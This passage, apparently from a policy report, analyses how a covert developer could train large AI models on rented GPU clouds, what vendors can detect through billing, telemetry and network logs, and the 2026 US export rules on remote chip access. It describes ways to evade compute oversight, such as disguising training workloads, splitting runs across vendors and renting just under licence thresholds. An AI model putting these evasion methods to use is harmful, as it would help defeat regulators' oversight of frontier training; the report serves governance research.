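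A covert developer could even do without operators on duty at night. If one failure a week waited eight hours for someone to wake up, the run would take about 5 percent longer. At $4 per GPU-hour, the idle cluster would cost $64,000 a week, compared with about $24,000 a week for the salaries of five extra operators on the earlier assumption. A developer that valued secrecy above money might accept the extra cost.

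### An estimate for 2,000 GPUs

The following estimate covers infrastructure staff only and excludes researchers and data engineers. It is a judgement built on explicit assumptions, since no published survey compares otherwise similar developers. The assumptions are:

- The developer has 250 nodes of eight GPUs at one site and uses them for one large run lasting a few months.
- The chip has been on sale for at least a year, so free software supports it well.
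- The staff are experienced, work 40 hours a week and share on-call duty.
- Software recovers from about 80 percent of failures.
- A developer with its own hardware keeps it in a rented data-centre hall, where the landlord runs the power and cooling.
- The managed cluster comes from one of the better vendors.

The figures are full-time posts.

| Work | Own hardware | Bare metal | Managed cluster |
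|---|---|---|---|
| Installing and repairing machines | 2–4 | 0 | 0 |
| Network and storage | 2 | 1–2 | 0–1 |
| Scheduler, health checks and node replacement | 2–3 | 2–3 | 0–1 |
| Training framework and speed | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Watching the run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **9–13** | **6–9** | **3–6** |

One technician could do all the repairs, about 5 to 12 a month at IBM's failure rates, if each took a day. Two to four make sense because the initial installation takes more people and because, with only one, nobody could replace a node while that person was away. To cover absences, small teams need at least two people who understand each critical system in every layer, even if one could do the daily work.

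The framework row is the same in every column because the vendor's service does not change who configures the training software. A customer of a company like Prime Intellect, which apparently helped with that software too, might need only one to three people in total. A training API would reduce that number further, but current ones mainly adapt existing models.

OPT-175B provides a partial check on the middle column. Meta credited ten people with training and monitoring the model, on about half as many GPUs as in that column. Ten is slightly above the range for bare metal, which is plausible because the tools were older and some of the ten also did research.

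For a team using a new chip, the upper end of each range would be more realistic, and even that might be too low. At both Upstage and Arcee, skilled staff spent time repairing or working around software that did not yet support their GPUs. An inexperienced team would also need more people, or might fail regardless of its size.

At the midpoints, moving from owned hardware to a managed cluster cuts the infrastructure team from 11 people to between four and five, or by about 60 percent. Assuming the project also has 15 researchers and data engineers, its total staff would fall by only a quarter, from 26 to about 20. For a covert developer, this reduction matters most if infrastructure engineers are the hardest people to recruit quietly. It helps less if researchers are harder to find or more likely to talk, because the project would still need the same number of them.

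### Why the estimate fails at the frontier

Trinity Large is a capable model, but Arcee was not trying to match the strongest ones. Atkins said its main target was the base version of GLM-4.5, an open model from mid-2025. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, also from 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, nearly 400 times as much as Trinity Large. Arcee's 2,048 GPUs would have needed 34 years to do that much computation at the speed Arcee achieved.

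To finish that amount of training in 100 days, a developer would need about 255,000 GPUs at Arcee's average speed, or about 115,000 if each GPU performed 500 trillion operations a second. The staffing estimate can't be applied to clusters this large without adjustment. For example, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has 25,000 nodes, and at IBM's failure rates, 500 to 1,250 of them would need repair each month. If each technician completed 20 repairs a month, repairs alone would require 25 to 63 technicians.

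The software work also changes at this size, because restarting the whole job after each failure becomes unworkable. Few organisations have operated a system like Meta's for 98,000 GPUs, so a small customer could not expect a vendor to have one ready.

The small team behind Meta's 16,000-GPU cluster suggests that some parts of a team don't need to grow with the cluster. A good scheduler or health check written for 2,000 GPUs may still be useful at 20,000. Headcount probably grows more slowly than the number of GPUs until the cluster is large enough to need new methods.

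The largest developers nevertheless rent a great deal of computing, mainly because a vendor may already have the chips, buildings and power they need. Meta, for example, has a $12 billion contract with Nebius. Developers that rent at this scale still have reason to keep infrastructure engineers. At $4 per GPU-hour, 100,000 GPUs cost about $3.5 billion a year, so making them 1 percent faster is worth $35 million, enough to pay 140 engineers at $250,000 each. On 2,048 GPUs, the same improvement is worth about $720,000, which would pay just under three engineers. A large developer can therefore afford to have people tune details that Arcee sensibly left alone.

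Large developers also want to protect their methods and keep control over several clusters from different vendors. Renting bare metal gives them more privacy, but they have to do more of the work themselves.

Arcee may be moving in the same direction. According to NVIDIA, Arcee plans to adopt Megatron for future large-scale pretraining and to build an "AI factory" for training and running its models. "AI factory" is NVIDIA's marketing term for a data centre devoted to AI, and it does not show who would own or operate the site. But a company that trains models repeatedly has more reason to build its own team than one that needs a single run. A covert developer that wanted to keep improving its model would have the same reason.

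### AI agents as operators

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line, could replace some of the remaining staff. They can read logs, edit code, compare software versions and start test jobs at any hour. They can also try to handle faults that nobody anticipated, unlike earlier automation such as ByteDance's ByteRobust, which follows rules that engineers wrote in advance.

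In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, including writing and running the experiments, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting studies. A further test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

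Infrastructure work may suit agents better than open-ended research because many of its tasks have a measurable result. To find a good PyTorch version, for example, an agent could install each one, run the same short test and record the speed. It could also have checked whether Upstage's code used the intended number format throughout. In both cases, a wrong answer would usually show up in the next measurement.

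Other faults don't give such quick feedback. An agent that picked the wrong explanation for a sudden rise in the model's error could waste days of training before anyone noticed. To investigate a problem that appears only at full scale, an agent would have to experiment on the whole cluster, which costs about $8,000 an hour with 2,048 GPUs. An agent with permission to restart jobs and delete files could also destroy the checkpoints needed for recovery.

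Two research case studies are weak evidence about whether agents can run a cluster for months, but they support the narrower conclusion that agents can do a substantial share of infrastructure engineers' programming. On a managed cluster, that might reduce the estimated team of three to six people to about two or three. This lower figure is a guess, and it assumes that the remaining people have the expertise to recognize when the agent's work is unreliable and take over when it fails.

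Agents need no separate hardware, but they cannot do physical repairs. People still have to replace cables, negotiate with vendors and decide whether a damaged run is worth saving. Agents would therefore save a smaller share of the team at a developer that owns its machines than at one that already rents a managed cluster.

A covert developer would also have to decide where to run the agent. A hosted agent sends its provider the logs and code it works on, which could reveal the size of the cluster and the purpose of the job. The developer could avoid this by running an open model on its own GPUs, provided that the model is good enough for the work. A model the size of Trinity Large takes up about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on one node of eight B200s, a small share of a 250-node cluster.

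## What a vendor can see of a customer's training

A vendor knows who pays for its machines, what it has rented out and for how long. It can usually measure how much electricity the machines draw and how much data passes between them. It can often tell from these records, without other information, that a customer is training a large model, and calculate the maximum amount of computation the training could have used. To learn what the model is for, it would have to look at the customer's code and data, or ask.

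### The records a vendor holds

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes which records GPU clouds collect. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small vendors and on interviews with six vendors between October 2023 and February 2024, so some terms may have changed since.

The least intrusive records concern identity and payment. Vendors collect names, billing addresses, bank or card details and sometimes government identity documents. They also log the IP address, time zone and language setting of the devices that connect. Customers can falsify much of this, and a company's real name may not reveal who controls it.

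To bill a customer, the vendor also needs to know how many GPUs the customer rented, of what type, and for how many hours. The customer can hardly falsify this information, because the vendor supplied the machines.

A vendor can learn more from telemetry, the readings it collects from its machines, which include power draw, GPU load and network traffic. Network switches can log the sender, receiver, size and time of each transfer without recording its contents. Vendors also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster. A training run exchanges a lot of data among its own nodes and little with the internet, whereas a chatbot service exchanges data with its users all day.

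Support tickets can contain almost anything. A customer who asks why a job has stalled usually has to send logs, which may include the number of nodes, the training framework, file names and the speed of each training step. The customer chooses what to send, but withholding information can delay a fix while the customer pays for an idle cluster.

The customer's most sensitive assets are its code, training data and model weights, and on rented nodes all three are on the vendor's hardware. According to Heim and colleagues, vendors look at them without permission only when cluster maintenance or the law requires it.

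The following table shows what a vendor could normally see if the customer used no special encryption. It is based on this account and on how each service works. The vendor's staff may look at much less.

| Information | Own hardware in a rented building | Bare metal | Managed cluster | Training API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number and type of GPUs | Only a rough guess from power and floor space, unless staff inspect the machines | Yes | Yes | Yes; the vendor assigns them |
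| Hours used | Roughly, from the electricity meter | Hours rented; actual use from power and traffic | Hours for each job | Every request |
| Power draw | For the room or rack | For each node | For each GPU | For each GPU, though customers may share it |
| Traffic between nodes | No | Yes, at the switches | Yes | Yes |
| GPU load and memory use | No | Difficult without the customer's help | Usually | Yes |
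| Logs and support tickets | About the building only | Whatever the customer sends | Scheduler records and tickets | Records of the whole job |
| Code, data and weights | No | On the vendor's machines, but the customer controls access | Often within technical reach, but contracts restrict access | Data and weights; not always the customer's code |

### Does a customer reveal more by handing over more work?

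In general, a vendor sees more of a customer's training as it supplies more of the infrastructure, but the increase is uneven. Its knowledge of a project's size grows most between housing hardware the customer owns and renting out bare metal. A data-center landlord has to estimate the number of GPUs from the power supply. If each B300 draws 1.8 kilowatts, an assumed figure that includes its share of the server and the network, 2,048 of them need about 3.7 megawatts. The landlord would know the total power, but other kinds of computing could use the same amount. A bare-metal vendor has the exact number of GPUs on its invoice.

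On a managed cluster, the vendor can also see where one job ends and another begins. The scheduler records which nodes ran a job, when it started and how often it restarted, so the vendor can tell one long run from a hundred short experiments. With a training API, the vendor also receives the data and stores the weights. However, a customer's program for Tinker, Thinking Machines' training API, can run on a laptop, so the company receives the training examples but not necessarily the code that selects them.

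How much a vendor learns about a customer's training can depend more on how much help the customer needs than on the type of service. A bare-metal customer with a difficult fault may tell the vendor's engineers more than a managed customer whose run goes smoothly. Prime Intellect learned even more about Trinity Large by working on the training itself. A customer that divides the work among several companies tells each of them less.

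A covert developer that rented bare metal instead of a managed cluster would mainly hide its code and the details of its jobs. The vendor would still see how many GPUs it rented and for how long.

### Estimating total computing from the bill

Heim and colleagues argue that vendors already hold most of the information needed to determine what type of work a customer is doing, such as training or inference (running a finished model to produce answers), and how much computing it used in total. They compare vendors to banks, which keep records, verify their customers' identities and question suspicious transactions. Under their proposal, vendors would do the same for the few customers that rent enough GPUs to train a frontier model, and could cut off those that broke the rules.

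The bill gives an upper limit on total computing:

C_max = G × t × P

G is the number of GPUs, t is the rental time in seconds and P is the peak speed of one GPU. The peak has to be the "dense" figure, since chip makers often advertise a "sparse" one that is twice as high because it counts skipped multiplications by zero. Assuming a dense 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the B300, the limit for 2,048 GPUs over the 33 days of Arcee's Trinity Large run is:

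2,048 × (33 × 86,400) × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ would raise the limit to 1.5 × 10²⁵.

By the 6 × N × D rule, the run needed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit. Most of the gap is unused capacity. GPUs spend much of a training step waiting for data from memory or other GPUs, and Arcee had accepted a fairly slow run on its new chips. Even Upstage's final speed on the B200 was about 23 percent of the same assumed peak. A small part of the gap comes from the counting rule, which leaves out some attention arithmetic and any recomputation of activations.

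A vendor that did not know the model's size would have to guess how much of the capacity the customer used. Heim and colleagues assume 34 percent in one example. That assumption would give 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Trinity Large, more than three times the real figure.

The upper limit is therefore more useful for clearing customers than for identifying violations. If a law applied to training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the vendor could rule out such a run from Arcee's bill alone. With a threshold of 10²⁵, the same bill would raise a false alarm. A cautious vendor would also have to double the limit, because such chips do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit and the vendor may not know which the customer uses.

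Longer rentals widen the gap. If a customer kept the 2,048 GPUs for six months, the limit would rise to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even if its largest single run were no bigger than Trinity Large. Scheduler records or network logs would let the vendor separate that run from the rest. A customer can also spread one run over several vendors, so each bill covers only part of it. Heim and colleagues therefore want vendors to track the rate of computing as well as the total.

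Measuring actual use could narrow the estimate, but the most common measure, GPU load, helps little. It usually means the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so it can be close to 100 percent while the chip does a tenth of the arithmetic it could. Counters inside the GPU measure arithmetic more directly, but Heim and colleagues write that vendors rarely collect this much detail about one customer, and that it is difficult to collect on bare-metal servers.

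### Recognising training from network traffic

Heim and colleagues suggested that a vendor could recognise large-scale training by its steady GPU load and regular traffic patterns between nodes. There was already some evidence that software could classify jobs this way. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang and Chen, 2022) released labelled records of computing jobs, mainly to help data centres run more efficiently. Heim and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on the records of more than 3,000 GPU jobs could tell ten AI model designs apart with 95 percent accuracy.

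They also had doubts about that result. Researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial cloud would have, and a 5 percent error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to the authorities. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two related problems as unsolved: classifying workloads without invading customers' privacy, and classifying them correctly when customers try to disguise them.

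Experiments since then have made progress on both. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a vendor's real position. It was a study with Huawei Cloud of why customers' training jobs ran slowly. The vendor's engineers knew which machines each customer had rented but not how many jobs were running on them. Existing diagnostic tools required changes to the customer's code, so *LLMPrism* used network logs the vendor already had.

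The LLMPrism system first links every pair of GPUs that exchange data, since GPUs working on different jobs do not need to communicate. Switches cannot detect traffic inside a server, so the system then merges groups of GPUs that occupy the same set of servers. From one minute of logs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, it found 19 training jobs, and the internal teams who used the cluster helped confirm the result.

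The system next uses the size and timing of the transfers to identify which method of parallelism each pair of GPUs is using. Pipeline parallelism produces transfers of equal size throughout a training step, while data parallelism produces a burst of transfers of varying sizes at the end. On five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, the system identified the method correctly for every pair. The bursts also mark the end of each step. On another job with 1,024 GPUs, the system's reconstructed timeline differed from the job's own records by less than 0.3 percent.

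A vendor can therefore learn the size, layout and pace of a training job without any access to the nodes. This probably applies to bare metal too, because the vendor usually still controls the network there. Some details would stay hidden. For example, Sirovatka and colleagues kept expert parallelism on Trinity Large within each eight-GPU node, where switches could not detect its traffic. But the nodes still had to exchange data at every step.

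Jiang and colleagues did not test whether their system could tell training from other work, because the platform was for training. They checked its accuracy only on internal users' jobs, because outside customers' settings were private.

### Recognising training from the chips

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether GPU telemetry can distinguish AI training from other work. They ran training, inference and other jobs, such as scientific simulation and video processing, on nine models of NVIDIA GPU. The 1,404 runs lasted about 117 GPU-hours in total, and the data included nine standard readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. A classifier correctly separated training from everything else 98.2 percent of the time. It also worked almost perfectly on undisguised jobs on a GPU model that it had not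 learned from.

A vendor can recognise training partly by its higher energy use. Processing a given piece of text takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference, because training adds a backward pass. A customer can spread that energy use over time but cannot avoid it.

Even with an accuracy of 98.2 percent, the classifier would raise frequent false alarms across many GPUs. It judged readings in 30-second windows and wrongly labelled 3.1 percent of the non-training windows as training. A GPU doing ordinary inference all day would produce 2,880 windows, about 90 of them false alarms. A vendor would have to combine results from many windows before acting, which should be possible for a run lasting weeks.

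The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the host machine's operating system. That is plausible for virtual machines, but on bare metal the customer often runs the operating system and could falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) addresses this problem by looking for signs of GPU use that can still be measured when nobody can trust the machine or its software.

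Another solution is to measure the electricity supply from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the GPU updated the model's parameters. The dip occurs because the update mostly involves moving data in and out of memory.

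Both teams also tried to disguise training as something else. Gargiulo and Kulp tested their classifier on four disguises, each time leaving the tested disguise out of the data it learned from. It caught at least 99 percent of samples for three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 percent for the fourth, which an extra rule aimed at the parameter update raised to at least 98 percent. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43 to 87 percent when the evader knew how an earlier version worked and used a disguise new to the classifier. It caught at least 99.6 percent when the evader tried to hide training spread over several GPUs.

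Disguises also reduce training speed, by 28 to 69 percent in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. At the upper end, a run would need more than three times as many GPU-hours, and the vendor would bill the customer for them.

Neither of these studies used more than eight GPUs for one job. A job on 2,000 GPUs would probably be easier to recognise, because hundreds of nodes would show the same rhythm and exchange data over the network. But knowing that a job is training is of limited help to a GPU cloud vendor, because training is an ordinary and lawful use of the machines. The vendor also needs to know how large the run is, who is behind it and what that customer has said it is doing.

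### Encryption and confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and data moving over a network. But a chip usually has to decrypt data to process it, and whoever controls the machine could then read it. Confidential computing reduces this risk by processing the data in a protected area of the chip that the machine's owner cannot read. NVIDIA's H100 and recent AMD and Intel server processors support this, and more vendors now offer it.

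A customer that used it could keep its code, data and weights from the vendor, even on a managed cluster. The vendor would still see the number of GPUs, the length of the rental, the power draw and that nodes were exchanging data. It could therefore calculate the same upper limit on total computing, and might still recognise training from its pattern of activity.

The same technology could also give vendors more information. The protected area can produce a signed statement about the program that ran inside it, so a customer could prove a chosen fact about its work, such as that it had not used a particular dataset, without revealing the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes adding meters to chips to count the computation they perform, with safeguards to show that the readings came from the right hardware. In 2024, Heim and colleagues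 considered such proofs promising but not yet fully tested in commercial use.

### Contracts, resellers and incentives

Contracts and privacy law can prevent a vendor from using information it can technically collect. European data protection law, for example, requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, so a vendor cannot assume it may use billing records to investigate customers. Heim and colleagues think collecting technical readings would need little change to existing policies, but that vendors should state clearly in their terms what they collect and why.

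When a customer rents through a reseller, the reseller knows the customer's name and takes the payment, while the company that owns the machines has the telemetry. The owner may see only that the reseller has rented 256 nodes. Unless the two share their records, neither can connect a suspicious job to the person behind it. Reselling is probably fairly common, judging by the signs of it in SemiAnalysis' tests.

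Vendors have little reason to look, which is perhaps the most important limit on what they see. They earn money by renting out GPUs, and asking about a customer's work could drive that customer to a competitor. Jiang and colleagues report, for example, that platforms like Huawei Cloud commonly recorded network traffic but made little use of it to understand training jobs. In their Huawei Cloud project, the researchers developed a way to do so because slow jobs were wasting expensive machines. A vendor could use the same data to look for covert training, but it would first need a legal duty or a commercial reason.

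### Customers' reasons for secrecy

Most customers that want to keep their work from a vendor have lawful reasons. Training methods and weights can be very valuable, and some vendors, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are also competitors that develop their own AI models. Training data may contain medical records or other information that the customer has promised to protect. SemiAnalysis also found weak separation between customers at several neoclouds, which means that any information the vendor can access could leak to others.

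Governments may also demand access to a vendor's records. Heim and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. They also cite US orders in 2022 under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A developer using a foreign vendor might reasonably worry that records of its work would end up with a rival state.

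A request for bare metal, encryption or limited access is weak evidence that a customer is breaking the law, because leading AI laboratories ask for the same things. A covert developer can make these requests without standing out, but a rule that treated them as suspicious would mostly affect honest customers. Heim and colleagues consider general access to customers' code and data unacceptable.

They propose a less intrusive check, in which a large customer declares what kind of work it will run and the vendor investigates only if its telemetry does not match the declaration. Kimpson (2026) tested a version of this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using one H200 running a small language model. The software learned the normal pattern of current when the GPU was idle or doing inference, and raised an alarm when the current departed from that pattern. It detected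 all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of correctly declared work.

One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. If that rate held for every GPU, a cluster of 2,048 would produce about 230 false alarms an hour, so a vendor would need to look for simultaneous alarms on many GPUs. The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator ran training during that recording, the software could later miss hidden training without any sign of failure. A GPU cloud could reduce this risk by making the recording itself before handing over the machines, but a regulator checking a developer's own hardware would not have that option.

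## The rules on checking GPU cloud customers

Few laws require a GPU cloud to find out what its customers train. Since 19 November 2026, a US export rule has required chip sellers and foreign data centres to check whether large customers belong to companies from China or certain other countries. The rule does not restrict customers from the United States or its allies, and none of the main AI laws elsewhere requires a vendor to report a large training run. A covert developer from the United States or an allied country could probably rent a large cluster without the vendor having to tell the authorities.

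### Egan and Heim's proposal

Banks have to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who their clients are and who owns them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out AI computing to run similar checks.

The scheme would apply only above a threshold, which the government and industry would set together. Egan and Heim wanted it high enough to spare ordinary customers and low enough to include anyone training a frontier model, and they expected the government to revise it as technology changed. Vendors would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need staff who could act on the reports, and other countries would need similar rules so that customers couldn't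 avoid the checks by moving abroad.

They mainly argued that renting out chips is easier to control than selling them. A government has little power over a chip once it has allowed its export, but a cloud vendor can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut off access at any time. Export controls at the time mostly covered physical chips, so companies that could not buy them could often rent them instead.

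How well such a scheme works depends heavily on how the law states the threshold. A limit in total FLOP matches the size of a training run, but a vendor can usually calculate only an upper bound on that total from its bills. A limit on the number of chips, which the US rule of 2026 uses, is easier to check but misses a customer that trains on fewer chips for longer.

### The 2024 proposed rule

US regulators came closest to Egan and Heim's scheme in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed customer checks for US vendors of "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). These vendors rent out computers on which customers run their own software.

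The proposal would have required vendors to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Vendors would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and customers' IP addresses, and foreign resellers of their services would have had to do the same. Vendors would also have had to report to BIS when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

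Unlike the later export rule, this last duty concerned training itself. But it applied only to foreign customers, so it would not have covered a covert developer in the United States.

BIS does not appear to have finalized the proposed rule, and a proposed rule is not legally binding. The proposal rested on a 2021 presidential order on cloud services and cybercrime and a 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. A June 2026 bill also suggests that no general reporting duty was in force. The Cloud Security Act, described in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), would allow cloud companies to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. One of the bill's sponsors said the companies needed "legal clarity" to do so.

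### Guidance and an unfinished bill

In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not expressly state whether this included chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre that rented them to a Chinese company. Imports of AI chips into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose sharply, according to an article in The National Law Review (2026).

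In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had published that January. It also issued guidance that advised chip sellers to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. If each B300 draws 1.8 kilowatts, as assumed earlier, 10 megawatts would power about 5,600 of them. The guidance did not require vendors to report customers.

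Commerce tightened its position with further guidance in 2026, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The department said it would enforce licence requirements for chips going to companies headquartered in China, even if the companies were located elsewhere. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. Customer checks are also a condition of selling some chips to China itself. A January notice in the Federal Register (2026) requires the recipient to have "rigorous" KYC procedures that prevent unauthorised remote access.

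Congress has considered giving BIS clearer powers. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities BIS can control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The act would not itself restrict anyone, because BIS would still have to decide which chips, countries and uses to cover, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

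Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Senate version, *S. 3519*, on 17 December 2025, and it was referred to the Banking Committee. It was still awaiting a vote at the end of July 2026, and no version had become law by 18 November. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier version, from September 2024, also stalled in the Senate.

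The two texts treat managed training differently. The Senate's version covers only IaaS. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out that this would cover a customer that rents bare metal but not the same customer on a managed training platform. The Senate's text would therefore probably not cover a training API. IAPS recommends adding "platform as a service", in which the vendor also supplies the software for building and running programs. The House's wording seems broad enough to cover even finished software that customers use online, which could give BIS power over access to AI models as well.

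Current training APIs mainly adapt existing models, which limits how much the gap in the Senate's text matters for training from scratch. The gap would matter more if vendors began to offer full pretraining through such APIs.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule on 15 November without waiting for Congress, and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November. An interim final rule is binding while the agency collects comments, and BIS is accepting them until 19 January 2027.

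The rule calls AI "super intelligence", but it applies to ordinary AI training and to other uses of advanced chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer such chips within a foreign country if it knows that they are going to a data centre that:

- provides or will provide computing to restricted companies, and
- gives those companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP".

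A company is restricted here if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides on each licence application individually, and its usual licence exceptions do not apply.

TPP, or total processing performance, measures the speed of a chip:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bits per number

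As in FLOP counts, each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The H100's peak speed at 16 bits is about 989.5 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in question.

A data centre cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several connected sites, because the rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres. Data centres are linked if a physical or digital network lets them operate together and share resources and work. It is less clear whether the operator must also add up the chips that separate restricted customers use. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, treats the question as unresolved. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note by the law firm WilmerHale, describes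 the count as covering all restricted companies' access. If that reading is correct, a data centre with ten small Chinese customers could need a licence even though none of them has enough chips for a large run.

The duty continues after delivery and falls on whoever holds the chips, including US companies' data centres abroad. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer, even if the chips never leave the building. A data centre that lawfully bought 2,000 GPUs for local customers would need a licence before renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. According to another article in The National Law Review (2026), sellers who ship without a licence must warn buyers about this duty.

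BIS also now interprets "for an entity" in the October 2023 control as including a restricted company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's total computing. This covers a Chinese company that rents all 600 H100s in a data centre, even though 600 H100s are below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. If the company instead rents 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s, it exceeds the new threshold but uses too small a share to meet the older test.

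### How much training the threshold allows

The National Law Review estimated how much hardware exceeds 12 million TPP.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

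This is a small cluster for AI training. At 54,000 TPP per chip, the 2,048 B300s that trained Trinity Large total about 111 million TPP, or nine times the threshold. The Korean cluster of 504 B200s totals 18 million, one and a half times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the threshold. Under the same power assumption as before, 223 B300s need about 0.4 megawatts, so the new limit also applies to data centres far smaller than those in the 2025 guidance.

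The threshold limits how many chips restricted companies can use at once, not how long they can use them. If 758 H100s run at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, together they perform:

758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

| Size of training run | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Trinity Large) | 50 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.6 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4) | 53 years |

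A restricted company that rented one or two fewer GPUs could therefore train a model like Trinity Large in under two months without triggering the new licence requirement, as long as other customers used at least half of the data centre. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rent would be about $2.3 million. The company could not train a frontier model this way in any useful time.

Newer chips reduce this allowance a little. The B300's figure of 54,000 apparently reflects its very fast 4-bit arithmetic. The figure would be 36,000 if it were based on the 16-bit speed assumed earlier, 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A Trinity-sized run in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 75 days instead of 50 on 222 B300s, which is just under the threshold.

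A developer could also rent just under the limit from several unrelated vendors. It is uncertain whether the vendors' data centres would count as "linked" if the developer connected them over the internet for one run, because the definition concerns networks that let the sites operate together.

### What a seller has to find out

A company needs a licence under the new threshold only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which under US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. The new rule sets out what a seller must do to show that it did not know.

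A chip seller has to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks and be able to provide it to BIS. Those checks have to cover whether people or companies based in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, or doesn't have it, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use and has to resolve the doubt before shipping the chips.

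This presumption makes it harder for a seller to avoid asking about a data centre's tenants and then claim ignorance. A data centre that wants new chips now has a commercial reason to check its tenants, because its supplier may otherwise refuse to sell.

The checks can extend to customers' customers. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to an AI company in Singapore with no Chinese owners. The licence requirement can still apply if the seller knows that the Singapore company is using them to train a model for a Chinese company, is helping to train such a model, or is supplying models to a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) traces this to BIS's explanation of the words "to or for". A data centre may therefore have to ask a tenant who its customers and owners are, and existing contracts may not require the tenant to answer.

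The law firms differ slightly on how much ownership matters. Most describe a restricted company by where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies owned or controlled by individuals or entities in the restricted countries. Holland & Knight writes that the instructions on customer checks appear to extend the meaning of "parent" from ownership to control. On the broader reading, a Singapore company controlled by a Chinese investor could be restricted even if it had no Chinese parent company.

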